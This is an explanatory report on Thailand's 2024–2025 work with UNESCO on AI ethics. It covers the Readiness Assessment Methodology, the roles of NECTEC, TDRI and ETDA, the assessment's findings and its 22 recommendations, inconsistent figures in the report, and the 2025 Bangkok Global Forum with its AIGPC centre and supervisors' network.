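# Thailand, ETDA and UNESCO: the AI readiness assessment and the 2025 Bangkok forum on the ethics of AI

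## Who did what when Thailand worked with UNESCO on the ethics of AI?

In 2024 and 2025 Thailand worked with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Thai researchers used a UNESCO method to assess how ready the country was to develop and use AI ethically, and in June 2025 Bangkok hosted UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, the first in the Asia-Pacific region. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a Thai public agency, ran a project to turn UNESCO's principles into a national plan. ETDA also hosted the forum for UNESCO. A different state body, under a different ministry, led the assessment, although Thai officials launched the assessment and the forum on the same day.

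### What UNESCO asked of its member states

The common starting point is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) (below, the Recommendation), which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, and governments apply it "on a voluntary basis" through laws or other measures that suit their constitutional practice.

The text starts from the values of human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more specific, covering proportionality, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public literacy, and governance that involves many stakeholders. For example, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should know when an AI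 system has informed a decision about them and be able to ask for an explanation.

The text then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. UNESCO conceded that the values and principles can conflict in practice, and left these conflicts to be judged case by case within human rights law. Two governments could therefore follow the text in good faith and adopt rather different rules. UNESCO also expected member states to start from very different levels of law, skill and infrastructure, so it promised in the text to develop a tool that interested states could use to assess their readiness.

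### How the assessment method works

That tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which UNESCO launched at the first Global Forum, in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the full questionnaire and a work plan. UNESCO's staff wrote the first draft, and more than 20 experts reviewed it in five sub-groups, one for each dimension. Nearly 60 countries were using RAM by December 2024, according to Asia Education Review's *Thailand to Host UNESCO's 3rd Global AI Ethics Forum in 2025* (2024). By June 2025, The Nation Thailand put the number above 70, including seven of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

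The questionnaire has five dimensions:

- Legal and regulatory: AI policy, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, due process, online safety, and the capacity of the public sector.
- Social and cultural: inclusion, public trust, the environment, health and culture.
- Scientific and educational: research output, AI talent, curricula and graduates.
- Economic: the labour market, company spending on AI, and investment.
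- Technical and infrastructural: connectivity, standards, computing capacity and official statistics.

Each dimension has qualitative and quantitative indicators. The qualitative ones require a description backed by documents. For example, the assessors report whether the country has a national AI strategy, then answer ten more questions, including whether anyone has assessed its efficacy, whether it has a budget, and whether its drafters consulted academics, business and civil society. UNESCO added these further questions so that a country could not satisfy the questionnaire just by having a strategy document. The quantitative indicators are figures such as AI publications per head, the share of people who use the internet, or the number of data centres. Many of these come from public datasets, and UNESCO can fill them in beforehand. If a dataset omits a country, the assessors may use local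 data, even if this makes the results less comparable.

UNESCO's work plan, which it offers as an example and not as a rule, has seven steps:

1. UNESCO identifies a participating country, in some cases at that country's request.
2. UNESCO secures high-level political support and launches a national team of officials, academics, civil society and business.
3. A local consultant or partner organisation may coordinate the team and pull its material together.
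4. A launch event follows, with training and an agreed action plan.
5. A workshop midway takes stock and looks for missing data.
6. A concluding workshop puts a draft report before a wider audience.
7. UNESCO and its partners publish the final report, with a roadmap of the institutions that the country should build or strengthen.

A country can later ask UNESCO to repeat the exercise and track its progress.

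The RAM produces no overall score or ranking of countries. UNESCO wrote that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other", though it allowed for comparison on particular topics. The country reports do include some rankings, but other organisations produced them for other purposes. The Thai report, for example, includes Thailand's seventh place in the International Telecommunication Union's 2024 cybersecurity index, which is not directly about ethics.

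No country can therefore pass or fail. But in a press release of 4 December 2024, *Thailand to host the first Asia-Pacific UNESCO Global Forum* (2024), ETDA called RAM a globally recognised standard and presented Thailand's alignment with it as reflecting the country's ability to use AI responsibly. The assessment was officially launched that same day, so there were no findings yet to support this claim.

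### Which Thai body did what

The acknowledgements of UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025; below, the RAM report) give the clearest record of who did what. The National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre, and its parent body, the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), led the assessment on behalf of the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation. They gathered the data and coordinated the other agencies. A team from the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy institute, worked on the consultations, the policy analysis and the recommendations. The European Union funded the work through a wider project that helps UNESCO member states implement the Recommendation, and UNESCO staff in Bangkok and at headquarters gave technical guidance.

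The same acknowledgements list ETDA as a contributor, one of two government agencies that UNESCO specifically thanked. TDRI was a little less clear about who did what when it released the report. Its web page for the publication, *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025), describes an assessment "conducted by UNESCO in partnership with Thai institutions". UNESCO supplied the method and published the result, but Thai institutions did most of the work in between.

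ETDA belongs to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. Its remit comes from the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)*, in ETDA's translation. The agency promotes electronic transactions and commerce, and it supports standards and rules that keep digital technology secure and trustworthy. The sections that define its duties do not mention AI, and its power to supervise businesses concerns electronic transaction services, so its role in AI is to provide guidance. It works mainly through its AI Governance Center, which develops tools and recommendations and trains and advises organisations, as the center's director, Rojana Lamlert, explained in Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice*.

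Chaichana Mitrpant is the executive director of ETDA. The agency's supervisory board appoints the director to a four-year term, with a limit of two consecutive terms. Chaichana still held the post on 19 September 2025, when ETDA signed an agreement with the Institute for the Promotion of Teaching Science and Technology (IPST) on an AI ethics curriculum for teachers, according to IPST (2025).

A press release from Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, *Thailand, Led by DPM Prasert, to Showcase Leadership in Hosting* (2025), presented the minister, Prasert Chanruangthong, as leading Thailand's work as principal host of the forum, with the research and education ministries as partners. ETDA, the digital ministry's agency, handled the hosting.

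The confusion over who led the assessment probably began at the launch, because anyone following the event through ETDA's website would have seen ETDA's name throughout. ETDA's *D-Day on December 4th* (2024), a notice from late November, invited the press to a single event at a Bangkok hotel that would open both the forum and the assessment. At the event, Chaichana sat on the panel about RAM with Irakli Khodeli, head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, and Chai Wuttiwiwatchai, director of NECTEC.

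Thai law allows ETDA to make agreements with foreign and international organisations on matters within its duties. But neither of ETDA's two announcements mentions a signed agreement with UNESCO, and both describe a partnership between UNESCO and the three ministries.

### ETDA's own project

While NECTEC ran the assessment, ETDA led a research project on turning the Recommendation's principles into policy that fits Thailand. UNESCO listed three expected results in the RAM report: a national implementation plan, greater public awareness of AI's effects on society, and a dashboard or similar tool for tracking progress. The description gives no deadline or budget.

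Once the assessment was complete, ETDA was to use its findings to draw up the action plan. Assessing before planning is sensible, but the findings would need regrouping, because RAM sorts them under five dimensions and ETDA's plan follows the Recommendation's eleven policy areas. For instance, gender, culture, the environment and health each have their own policy area, but RAM puts all four under the social and cultural dimension. Any gaps in the assessment would also carry over into the plan.

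### From launch to validation in five months

NECTEC and its partners collected material through surveys, interviews and meetings. More than 30 institutions took part in the surveys and interviews. UNESCO recorded four larger events.

| Date | Event | Attendance | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2024 | Official launch | 168 | Opening of the project, jointly with the forum |
| 19 February 2025 | First feedback session | 114 | Legal, economic and technical dimensions |
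| 14 March 2025 | Second feedback session | 89 | Legal dimension (continued), social and cultural, scientific and educational |
| 6 May 2025 | National validation workshop | Over 100 | Draft findings and recommendations |

Adding up the attendance figures would not give the number of people consulted, because the same people could have attended several meetings. The launch audience also included embassy delegates and senior officials, many of whom may have come for the forum announcement. The two feedback sessions were more substantial, because participants split into focus groups on particular dimensions and responded to preliminary findings.

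Civil society's role is less well documented. UNESCO thanked civil society organisations for their input and counted them among the 30 or so institutions, but that figure does not show how many there were. For both feedback sessions, the RAM report lists participants only from the public sector, the private sector and academia. The second session covered inclusion, gender, culture and health, subjects on which groups representing disabled people, ethnic minorities or the rural poor would have had the most to say. Judging by the published record, the Thai meetings fell short of the Recommendation's call for monitoring with broad participation, including by vulnerable people.

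The work also moved quickly. The validation workshop came five months after the launch, and the forum opened seven weeks later. TDRI posted the finished report on 26 June 2025, during the forum. The fixed international deadline probably helped to get the report out, but it would have left little time for a second round of questions if the first had revealed gaps.

### What an assessment of this kind can establish

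UNESCO's methodology document describes two ways to divide the work. The main text assigns the assessment to an "independent consultant/ research organization", with a national team in support. In the annex, the national team leads, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the assessment. Thailand's arrangement is closer to the annex. TDRI, a research institute outside the ministries, was brought in, but a state centre acting for a ministry kept the lead.

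That ministry and the digital ministry had developed Thailand's National AI Strategy and Action Plan for 2022 to 2027. The prime minister chairs the committee that carries out the strategy, and the top civil servants of both ministries serve as its secretaries. NSTDA had written one of the AI ethics guidelines that the RAM report counts among Thailand's achievements, and ETDA had written two others. The assessors were therefore, to a fair extent, reviewing their own institutions' work. The Recommendation allows self-evaluation, but this overlap affects how far a reader should rely on different parts of the report.

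The most reliable parts of the assessment are those an outsider can check. Public records show whether a statute contains a certain right, whether procurement rules require an ethics review, and how many data centres the country has, so it makes little difference who looks these up. Criticism of the government also deserves some trust, because there was no obvious reason to invent it. For example, the assessment says that the annual reports on the National AI Strategy lack any detailed analysis of its limitations, which is awkward for the ministry's own research centre to publish.

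Judgements about how well things work are weaker evidence. An agency that answers a survey about its own guidelines can confirm that it issued them, but is poorly placed to show that anyone follows them. RAM assesses the whole country, not individual AI systems, so it cannot show whether a particular hospital tool or welfare system treats people fairly. UNESCO has a separate instrument for that, the Ethical Impact Assessment. The validation workshop does not fill the gap either, because "validation" here meant that participants heard a presentation and commented on it. UNESCO's name on the cover does not mean that it endorses every finding, since a standard notice inside states that the opinions are the authors' and do not commit the organisation.

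The government's preferences could most easily have influenced the choice and order of the recommendations, since officials helped decide which were urgent. A repeat assessment would partly check for this. UNESCO suggested one in the RAM report for after the National AI Strategy ends in 2027, and a research organisation that had no part in writing the strategy could lead it.

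## What did the assessment find, and what did it put first?

The assessors found that Thailand had good internet access, an ambitious AI strategy and a public that was mostly keen on AI, but few rules or institutions to protect people when an AI system treats them unfairly. They made 22 recommendations, rating 14 high priority and four low. The low-priority ones included stronger legal safeguards for human rights.

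### Law: few protections written for AI

In 2025 Thailand had no statute specifically on AI. The closest substitute was the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) of 2019, which gives people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and to withdraw consent. But UNESCO noted in the RAM report that the PDPA contains no explicit right to object to automated decisions. If a bank's software turned down a loan application, the applicant could ask to see the data and have errors corrected, but could not point to a provision of the PDPA for contesting the automated decision.

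The applicant might not know that software had made the decision, because no Thai law specifically required companies or agencies to tell people when they used AI on them. The assessors thought that hiding the use of AI could count as deception under consumer law, and that the PDPA's transparency rules would help where personal data were involved. People harmed by AI could sue under general tort law, or under a 2008 law on unsafe products, which does not require proof of fault but applies only if the AI system counts as a product. Nobody had formally evaluated how well these laws deal with harm from AI. Few people knew their existing rights well. In one survey, 87.8% of respondents had heard of the PDPA, but only 3.72% had a strong understanding of it.

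Government purchasing has a similar gap, because Thai rules do not require anyone to check whether an AI system might violate people's rights. An agency that wants to spend more than 100 million baht of the national budget on a computer project needs approval from a central committee, which reviews only technical feasibility and financial efficiency. The rule does not cover smaller projects. Agencies can also use a faster procedure to buy from suppliers registered with the Digital Economy Promotion Agency. This could speed up a purchase of AI, but the certification for the scheme covers only technical standards.

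### Society: wide access, uneven benefit

In 2024, 89.5% of people in Thailand used the internet. The share was 96.1% in Bangkok and 86.9% outside municipal areas, and it was almost the same for men and women. The differences are larger in what people can do online. Most government AI tools work in Central Thai, although the country has 62 ethnolinguistic groups. The assessors also found that the design of these tools often excludes people with disabilities or limited literacy, and that agencies rarely consult the public before introducing them. Universities have begun to collect language data for the northeastern, northern and southern dialects, but no national policy guides this work.

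Women make up 26.6% of information technology professionals and 16.7% of software developers. In 2024, the school authorities surveyed pupils in grades 3 to 12 and identified about 456,000 girls with an aptitude for science, compared with 374,000 boys, so a lack of early ability does not seem to explain women's low share of these jobs.

Thais are unusually enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 81% were excited about AI products and 73% trusted AI not to discriminate, although only 46% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. UNESCO saw this enthusiasm as something the national strategy could build on. But the assessors described public understanding of AI as weak, so some of the trust may come from people not knowing what can go wrong.

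### Science and the economy: the missing 80,000

Thailand spent 195.6 billion baht on research and development in 2021, or 1.21% of GDP. Its researchers published about 18 AI papers per million people in 2023. One regional database listed only 52 AI researchers in the country, and the assessors found no granted Thai AI patents. Ethics was a small part of this output. A search of the national journal database in May 2025 found 90 articles with both "AI" and "ethics" in the title or abstract.

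In business, an ETDA survey found that 18% of organisations used AI and another 74% were preparing to. The assessors called this "promising momentum" in their summary, but later presented the same 74% as a sign that adoption was uneven. Either reading is possible, because an organisation that has only discussed AI and one about to launch a system might both say they are preparing.

The best-known economic finding is a shortage of 80,000 AI specialists, which TDRI listed among the five key insights when it released the assessment. The figure comes from the research ministry, which published it while launching a training policy. Other numbers in the assessment make it hard to interpret:

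- TDRI counted 22,800 job advertisements related to AI between April 2024 and March 2025.
- The state's Big Data Institute counted about 32,000 people working in data and AI at the end of 2024, of whom only some 700 had jobs specific to AI.
- The assessors themselves wrote that job market data showed "limited demand for AI skills".

There may well be a shortage, particularly of experienced people. The Big Data Institute found only 800 project managers and senior specialists in the whole field, and employers told the consultancy PwC that a lack of skilled staff was holding back adoption. But the figure of 80,000 is probably a forecast, or an estimate that includes many jobs that only partly involve AI, rather than a count of vacancies.

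### Infrastructure: what 0.59 data centres per million people means

Thailand had no established system for testing, auditing or certifying AI. Its national bodies for measurement, standards and laboratory accreditation were not yet equipped to check whether an AI system is fair, robust or explainable. An agency or hospital that wanted independent proof of this before buying a system would have had no recognised Thai scheme to use.

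UNESCO also described the country's data centres as limited, at 0.59 per million people. The assessors took their count from Data Center Map, an online directory, which listed 33 centres in Bangkok and 9 in other provinces. Dividing these 42 centres by a population of about 71 million gives 0.59.

This figure counts buildings, so a new data centre would raise it by about 0.014 whether it is a small server facility or a huge campus full of AI chips. In 2024, companies applied to invest 240 billion baht in Thai data centres and cloud services. If they build even part of this, the country's computing power could grow several times over while the figure hardly changes. The assessors also gave no equivalent for any other country, so it is unclear what they were comparing Thailand with. Electrical capacity in megawatts, or the number of AI processors that Thai users can rent, would be a better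 measure.

The count is more useful for showing where the centres are. Almost four in five are in Bangkok, and the assessors noted that the southernmost town is roughly 1,200 km away. That distance matters for services that need an instant response, but much less for training a model, which a researcher can do remotely over a good connection.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the other numbers contradict each other, most clearly those for the Anti-Fake News Center, a government unit that checks online claims. UNESCO says that the centre tracked 1.08 billion suspicious messages between 2019 and 2023 and verified 49,725 of them as false or misleading. But in the next sentence it says that about half of the verified messages were factual and 36% were false. Most likely, the centre checked 49,725 messages and found about 17,900 of them false. These messages supposedly reached 348.8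 million people, almost five times the population of Thailand, so that figure must count repeated views.

There are several smaller problems:

- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics accounted for 29% of graduates in 2022, 32% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. The assessors did not explain the sudden drop, and they used the 2022 figure to argue that Thailand was ahead of the United Kingdom and Australia.
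- They described "steady improvement" in a United Nations index of online participation, although Thailand's score fell from 0.784 in 2022 to 0.753 in 2024.
- They put the number of public government datasets at more than 10,000 in one place and about 28,800 in another.
- They cited a survey by the technology company Cisco in which 53% of Thai organisations spent 10 to 30% of their IT budgets on AI. This is hard to square with the 18% that used AI in ETDA's survey, unless Cisco asked mainly large companies or many were paying for preparation.

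These contradictions appear in both versions of the RAM report, UNESCO's from June 2025 and the revised one from August. The two versions have substantially the same executive summary and the same findings on law, society, science and the economy, and their contents pages list the same 22 recommendations. The revisions are mostly to layout, spelling, footnotes and figure numbers. The August version also adds a preface by Supachai Pathumnakul, the top civil servant at the research ministry, who listed support for the National AI Strategy as the first of the project's three objectives.

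None of this affects the legal findings, but the trends and totals need checking against their original sources before anyone uses them to set a target.

### The 22 recommendations

The assessors sorted their recommendations into six groups and gave each one a priority and a timeline. The table follows the August version.

| Group | High priority (2025–2026) | Medium priority (2025–2028) | Low priority (2025–2030) |
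|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Framework for sharing and pooling data; risk assessment framework | None | Legal safeguards for human rights and algorithmic accountability; AI procurement guideline |
| Institutions and governance | Monitoring and evaluation of the National AI Strategy; AI testing facilities and standards; national AI governance and international cooperation | None | None |
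| Capacity building | AI literacy and ethics in schools and universities; incentives for retraining workers; AI course for officials | None | None |
| Inclusion and well-being | Digital and AI skills for vulnerable groups | Accessibility standards; local centres where residents help design AI | Cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Investment | AI consultancy for businesses; AI infrastructure; investment in data pooling; green energy for data centres | None | None |
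| Research and innovation | Research spending of 2.5% of GDP by 2030 | Copyright exceptions and patent guidelines; regulatory sandbox | Scientific research and institutional collaboration |

Several high-priority items directly address the findings. A testing system would fill the gap in certification. Monitoring would supply the critical detail missing from the strategy's annual reports. The training course for officials would be open to all government employees and cover ethics, whereas the existing digital academy taught only IT staff. The governance recommendation is for a national centre that builds on ETDA's expertise.

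However, 14 of the 22 items are rated high and due by the end of 2026, so the list does little to help a government with limited staff decide where to start, though the low ratings are more informative.

### Does the ranking fit the findings?

UNESCO gave no general criterion for the ratings. It introduced the summary table by saying only that the timelines match the priority levels "in advancing the implementation of UNESCO's recommendations". The assessors gave reasons for just two ratings, both in the investment group. They rated business consultancy high because it would make Thailand more competitive and economically resilient, and rated data pooling high because it would speed up the digital economy and AI adoption.

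The assessors concluded that Thailand lacked the legal safeguards needed for transparency, fairness and accountability, yet they put legal safeguards for human rights in the lowest priority category. They rated all four investment recommendations high priority but allowed until 2030 for a right to object to automated decisions. This ranking is odd if the aim is to carry out the Recommendation, which starts from human rights and dignity. It also fits poorly with the foreword, where Lidia Brito, UNESCO's acting head of social and human sciences, wrote that developers should be accountable for putting human rights ahead of profits.

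The best defence of the ranking is that the high-priority risk assessment framework also covers rights. It would set criteria for judging risks to fundamental rights, safety and fairness, starting with areas such as healthcare, policing and finance. The assessors also suggested that the government consider compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, so that victims receive compensation even when it is unclear who is responsible. The framework could be ready sooner than an amendment to the PDPA, which has to go through parliament. On this view, a low ranking mainly reflects how long a recommendation will take, since all 22 start in 2025 and the low-priority ones have longer to finish.

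This defence works fairly well for the PDPA, but it does not explain the ranking as a whole. A procurement guideline needs no new law, and Thai officials could adapt UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. The assessors warned that the lack of guidance was leading to "an increase in the deployment of opaque systems in public services". Yet they allowed only until 2026 for a legal framework on data sharing and for a green energy programme that would require new power plants and changes to electricity rules, so they cannot have ranked these two by speed.

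Individual rights are also needed alongside a risk framework, because the framework relies on developers and agencies to examine their own systems. The assessors wanted it to encourage self-assessment without burdening low-risk products. If a developer's assessment misses something, only the PDPA amendment would let a person who has lost a loan or a benefit challenge the result.

The timelines also put some steps in the wrong order. The accessibility standards, due by 2028, would take effect through public purchasing criteria, but the general guideline on purchasing AI is not due until 2030. The boot camps for vulnerable groups, due by 2026, would teach people to use tools such as voice assistants, but the language data needed to build these tools for speakers of minority languages might not be ready until 2030.

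A better ranking would move the procurement guideline into the first group, because it is cheap, does not depend on parliament, and would apply to the systems the government controls most. The PDPA amendment could keep its long timeline and still be a high priority, with drafting starting at once.

### Could Thailand spend 2.5% of GDP on research?

The most expensive recommendation is to raise research spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2030, with 0.5 to 0.7% of GDP for AI alone. Based on 2021 GDP, the overall target would mean about 404 billion baht a year, roughly double what Thailand spent that year. Research spending rose from 1.00% of GDP in 2017 to 1.21% in 2021, according to the chart UNESCO included in the June version. At that pace, it would reach about 1.7% by 2030. The government's target, which the assessors mentioned elsewhere, was 2%.

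The AI target is much further from being met. It equals 81 to 113 billion baht a year at the 2021 size of the economy, or two to three times the government's total research spending that year. The government had set aside 1.29 billion baht for AI research from 2023 to June 2024, about 0.9 billion a year. Grants for AI projects from Thailand Science Research and Innovation, a state funding body, fell from about 875 million baht in 2021 to 476 million in 2024, so public funding for AI research was not clearly rising either.

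Companies would therefore have to pay for most of the increase, and there was little sign that they would. Thai programming and consultancy businesses spent just 47.5 million baht on training, research, planning and development in 2022. The assessors did not explain how they arrived at 0.5 to 0.7%, or how the government could persuade companies to contribute.

The overall target may also have been added late. The executive summary lists only three recommendations on research and innovation, omitting this one, and the introduction to that group still refers to "three key actions" although four follow. The assessors dated the 1.21% figure to 2021 in the findings but to 2024 when they argued for the target. They also called Thailand's research spending low because it ranked 34th of 133 countries, which is well above the middle.

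Their advice on how to spend the money is more convincing. Thailand mostly imports its AI, so they suggested it concentrate on adapting existing technology to fields such as medicine, energy and manufacturing, and leave developing large general-purpose models to others. The government could follow that advice with its existing budget.

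## What happened at the Bangkok forum, and what came of it?

The Global Forum on the Ethics of AI is UNESCO's main meeting on how governments are applying the Recommendation. It was held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, after earlier meetings in Prague and in Kranj, Slovenia. There, UNESCO launched two international networks, one for authorities that supervise AI and one for civil society and academia, and Thailand announced a regional centre, the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). The supervisors' network has since met, elected chairs and looked for new members. The AIGPC was still being set up a year later, and its application for formal UNESCO status is expected to run until early 2028.

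### Four days in Bangkok

UNESCO and the Thai government co-hosted the forum, whose theme was "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion". Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* listed human rights, gender equality and sustainability as the main subjects. The European Union has co-funded the forums since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

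The forum had 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events, according to IRCAI's *12 Best Papers Recognized for Advancing Ethical AI at the Global Forum* (2025). IRCAI, a Slovenian research centre under UNESCO's auspices, organised a call for papers with UNESCO. The research workshop had a track on the technical side of AI governance and an interdisciplinary one, and UNESCO later published 36 of the workshop's abstracts.

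On Tuesday 24 June, the day before the formal opening, ministers and senior officials from more than 20 countries discussed international cooperation, and members of the new supervisors' network met privately. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, and Paetongtarn Shinawatra, then Thailand's prime minister, opened the forum on Wednesday. UNESCO launched the supervisors' network on Thursday. Outside the venue, Thailand held a Bangkok AI Week for the public, with exhibitions, workshops and displays by start-ups and technology companies.

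### How many people came?

During the forum, ETDA's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025) mentioned leaders and experts from 104 countries. Two weeks after the forum, IRCAI put attendance at over 1,200 people from 88 countries. In January 2026, IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) raised this to over 2,700 people from 90 countries.

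Nobody seems to have explained the differences. The number of participants more than doubled between IRCAI's two announcements, but the number of countries rose by only two, so most of the extra people probably came from countries already on the list. The later total may include people who followed online or local visitors to side events. ETDA's figure of 104 countries could be based on registrations, since ETDA published it on the forum's second day. The lower figure is safer for attendance at the main sessions because several participating organisations used it soon afterwards.

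The Thaiger's *UNESCO* counted 35 ministers and 13 intergovernmental bodies among the forum's guests, along with companies such as SAP, Microsoft and Salesforce. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, sent a recorded speech about the association's existing work. According to ASEAN's *Recorded Remarks at the 3rd UNESCO Global Forum*, this included a guide on AI governance and ethics, an expanded version of the guide, and a roadmap for responsible AI. Southeast Asian governments therefore already had regional guidance when Thailand offered them a centre.

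### A challenge from the side events

Some scholars and campaigners wanted a broader discussion. Two linked side events, on 23 and 24 June, brought together researchers, civil society groups, indigenous leaders and young people. The first was about AI ethics at a time of global insecurity, and the second about the path for Asia and the Pacific in a "fractured world". The participants issued a joint statement, the BRIDGES Coalition's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, which they called an "Outcome Challenge". The statement argues for an AI ethics grounded in lived experience, cultural plurality and care for the planet, against a background of climate crisis and digital inequality.

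The statement was a fairly friendly challenge, better read as an attempt to influence UNESCO's agenda from inside than as a verdict on the forum by its critics. *From Dialogue to Action* (Sellick, 2025) explained that the BRIDGES Coalition belongs to a UNESCO programme and organised the events with Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. ETDA was also a partner in the first event, according to Globethics (2025), an ethics organisation that helped to run it.

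### What the leaders said, and what the money was

Azoulay praised Thailand for combining tradition with modern technology. She warned that AI could widen the gap between people who have the skills to benefit from it and those who do not, according to The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*. Most of the speech described work UNESCO was already doing, which included training more than 8,000 judges and other legal professionals on AI and setting up a business council that includes Microsoft, Salesforce and Lenovo.

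Paetongtarn's three aims were to spread the benefits of AI, prevent its misuse and put people first. Her examples included helping farmers manage water, helping doctors diagnose disease earlier, and retraining workers who might lose their jobs. She also promised a tool to track how UNESCO's member states were implementing the Recommendation. It would be broader in scope than the dashboard in ETDA's own project, which was part of a plan for Thailand. ETDA did not mention a tracking tool when it described the AIGPC's work a year later.

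The figures attracted more attention. The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025) reported these from the prime minister's speech:

- More than $15.4 billion (about 503 billion baht) committed to core infrastructure.
- More than $61 million (about 2 billion baht) for an open-source AI platform and a national data centre.
- More than $150 million (about 4.9 billion baht) in "targeted impact" across key industries.
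- Training targets of 10 million AI users, 90,000 professionals and 50,000 developers.

The first figure is probably largely private investment rather than a government budget for ethical AI. It is more than two and a half times what the whole country, including private companies, spent on research and development in 2021. In 2024 alone, companies' applications to invest in Thai data centres and cloud services came to almost half of the first figure. The third figure may not be spending, since "impact" could mean the expected benefit to those industries. Only the figure of about $61 million looks like an ordinary public programme.

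ETDA also reported a goal of at least 4 billion baht in economic value from AI initiatives by 2027. This is less than 1% of the infrastructure figure, so the two are very unlikely to refer to the same programme. The goal probably covers a small set of government projects. None of the reported sums was set aside for the AIGPC, the only new institution that Thailand announced at the forum.

### The AIGPC: announced in 2025, still being set up in 2026

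The digital minister, Prasert, presented the centre on 24 June at the ministerial session, which he co-chaired with UNESCO's Lidia Brito. The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* described it as a proposal for a centre that would help governments compare policies, train officials and developers, and promote research into fair and transparent AI. The next day, Prasert said it would also deal with deepfakes and automated scams.

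Paetongtarn announced the centre, previously a proposal, in her opening speech, and ETDA's press release called this the "Official Launch". She also met Azoulay, and ETDA reported that the two had agreed to make the AIGPC a "UNESCO Regional Partner" for implementing the Recommendation. ETDA did not explain what duties or funding came with the title. UNESCO's Irakli Khodeli later supported the general idea, telling The Thaiger that UNESCO saw the centre as a regional hub for building AI skills in ASEAN.

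ETDA already had an AI Governance Center before the launch. In June 2026, a year after the launch, Thailand4 reported that ETDA said this older centre was "set to become" the AIGPC and that ETDA was still restructuring the centre's mission and operations. Thailand's 2025 launch was therefore mainly a new name and a regional role for an existing unit.

The planned services had since become more specific. The AIGPC would help organisations assess their readiness, analyse risks, design internal rules and monitor AI systems after introducing them. It would also help other countries adapt AI governance to their own laws and infrastructure, without treating any one country as the model. This could be useful in a region that already has guidelines but where governments may lack people who know how to apply them. However, the 2026 description left out the certification programmes that ETDA had promised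 in 2025, even though the assessment had found no established system for certifying AI in Thailand.

The AIGPC has had at least some activity under its new name. It held its annual conference in Bangkok at the start of ETDA's AI Governance Week, which ran from 29 June to 3 July 2026. IRCAI sent a speaker to a panel there on turning global frameworks into everyday practice (IRCAI, 2026). But a conference is much easier to organise than an advisory service for several countries, and ETDA's announcement did not name any foreign government the centre had helped.

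### The long road to Category 2

The Thai government's larger aim at the forum was for the AIGPC to become a Category 2 centre, an institute that a member state funds and runs under UNESCO's auspices. The RAM report proposed this status for a centre built on ETDA's expertise. Quamnet, a financial news site, reported that the launch included support towards Category 2 status.

Category 2 status would give the centre a recognised place in UNESCO's work, which might help it attract partners and trainees from neighbouring countries. Thailand would still have to pay for it, and the status would not give the centre any authority over other governments.

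ETDA said the process includes feasibility studies, committee reviews and UNESCO's own evaluation, and expected these to continue through early 2028. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum* also called the status a long-term goal. In late 2026 the AIGPC is therefore a candidate for Category 2 status and is not a UNESCO centre.

This timetable fits badly with Thailand's other plans. The assessors wanted the work on national AI governance done by 2026. If UNESCO approves the centre in 2028, the National AI Strategy that the centre was meant to support will already have expired. ETDA can train officials and publish tools without UNESCO's approval, so that work need not wait. But the government that writes the next strategy will also have to decide whether to keep paying for a regional centre.

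### Did the plan survive the change of government?

Thai politics was already unstable when the forum opened. According to The Nation, Prasert assured reporters that the AI plan would continue uninterrupted even if the cabinet was reshuffled.

On 1 July 2025, less than a week after Paetongtarn's speech, the Constitutional Court suspended her from office, and in late August it removed her. Parliament then elected Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of another party, as prime minister. By July 2026 the digital minister was Chaichanok Chidchob. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Chaichanok cited both the AIGPC and the 2025 forum as evidence of Thailand's efforts at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva that month.

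Prasert's assurance has held up reasonably well for the centre. A new minister adopted the project, and ETDA kept working on it, likely in part because the AIGPC belongs to a permanent agency and grew out of a unit that already had staff and a programme. A regional centre backed by UNESCO is also easy for any government to support.

It is less clear whether the rest of the plan went ahead without interruption. A favourable mention in a speech does not show that the centre kept its budget, or that the training programmes are on course to reach 10 million people. ETDA's June 2026 update covered the centre's role and timetable but gave no figures for its staff or funding.

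### Two networks without powers

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS) was UNESCO's main initiative at the forum. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, attended the closed session on 24 June, where members discussed priorities and UNESCO explained the benefits of joining (CNPD, 2025). So the network already had some members before its official launch on 26 June.

Membership is open to public bodies that work on AI regulation, data protection, digital governance, cybersecurity or the oversight of innovation, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a university's copy of a UNESCO notice. Countries like Thailand can therefore take part without a dedicated AI regulator or an AI law.

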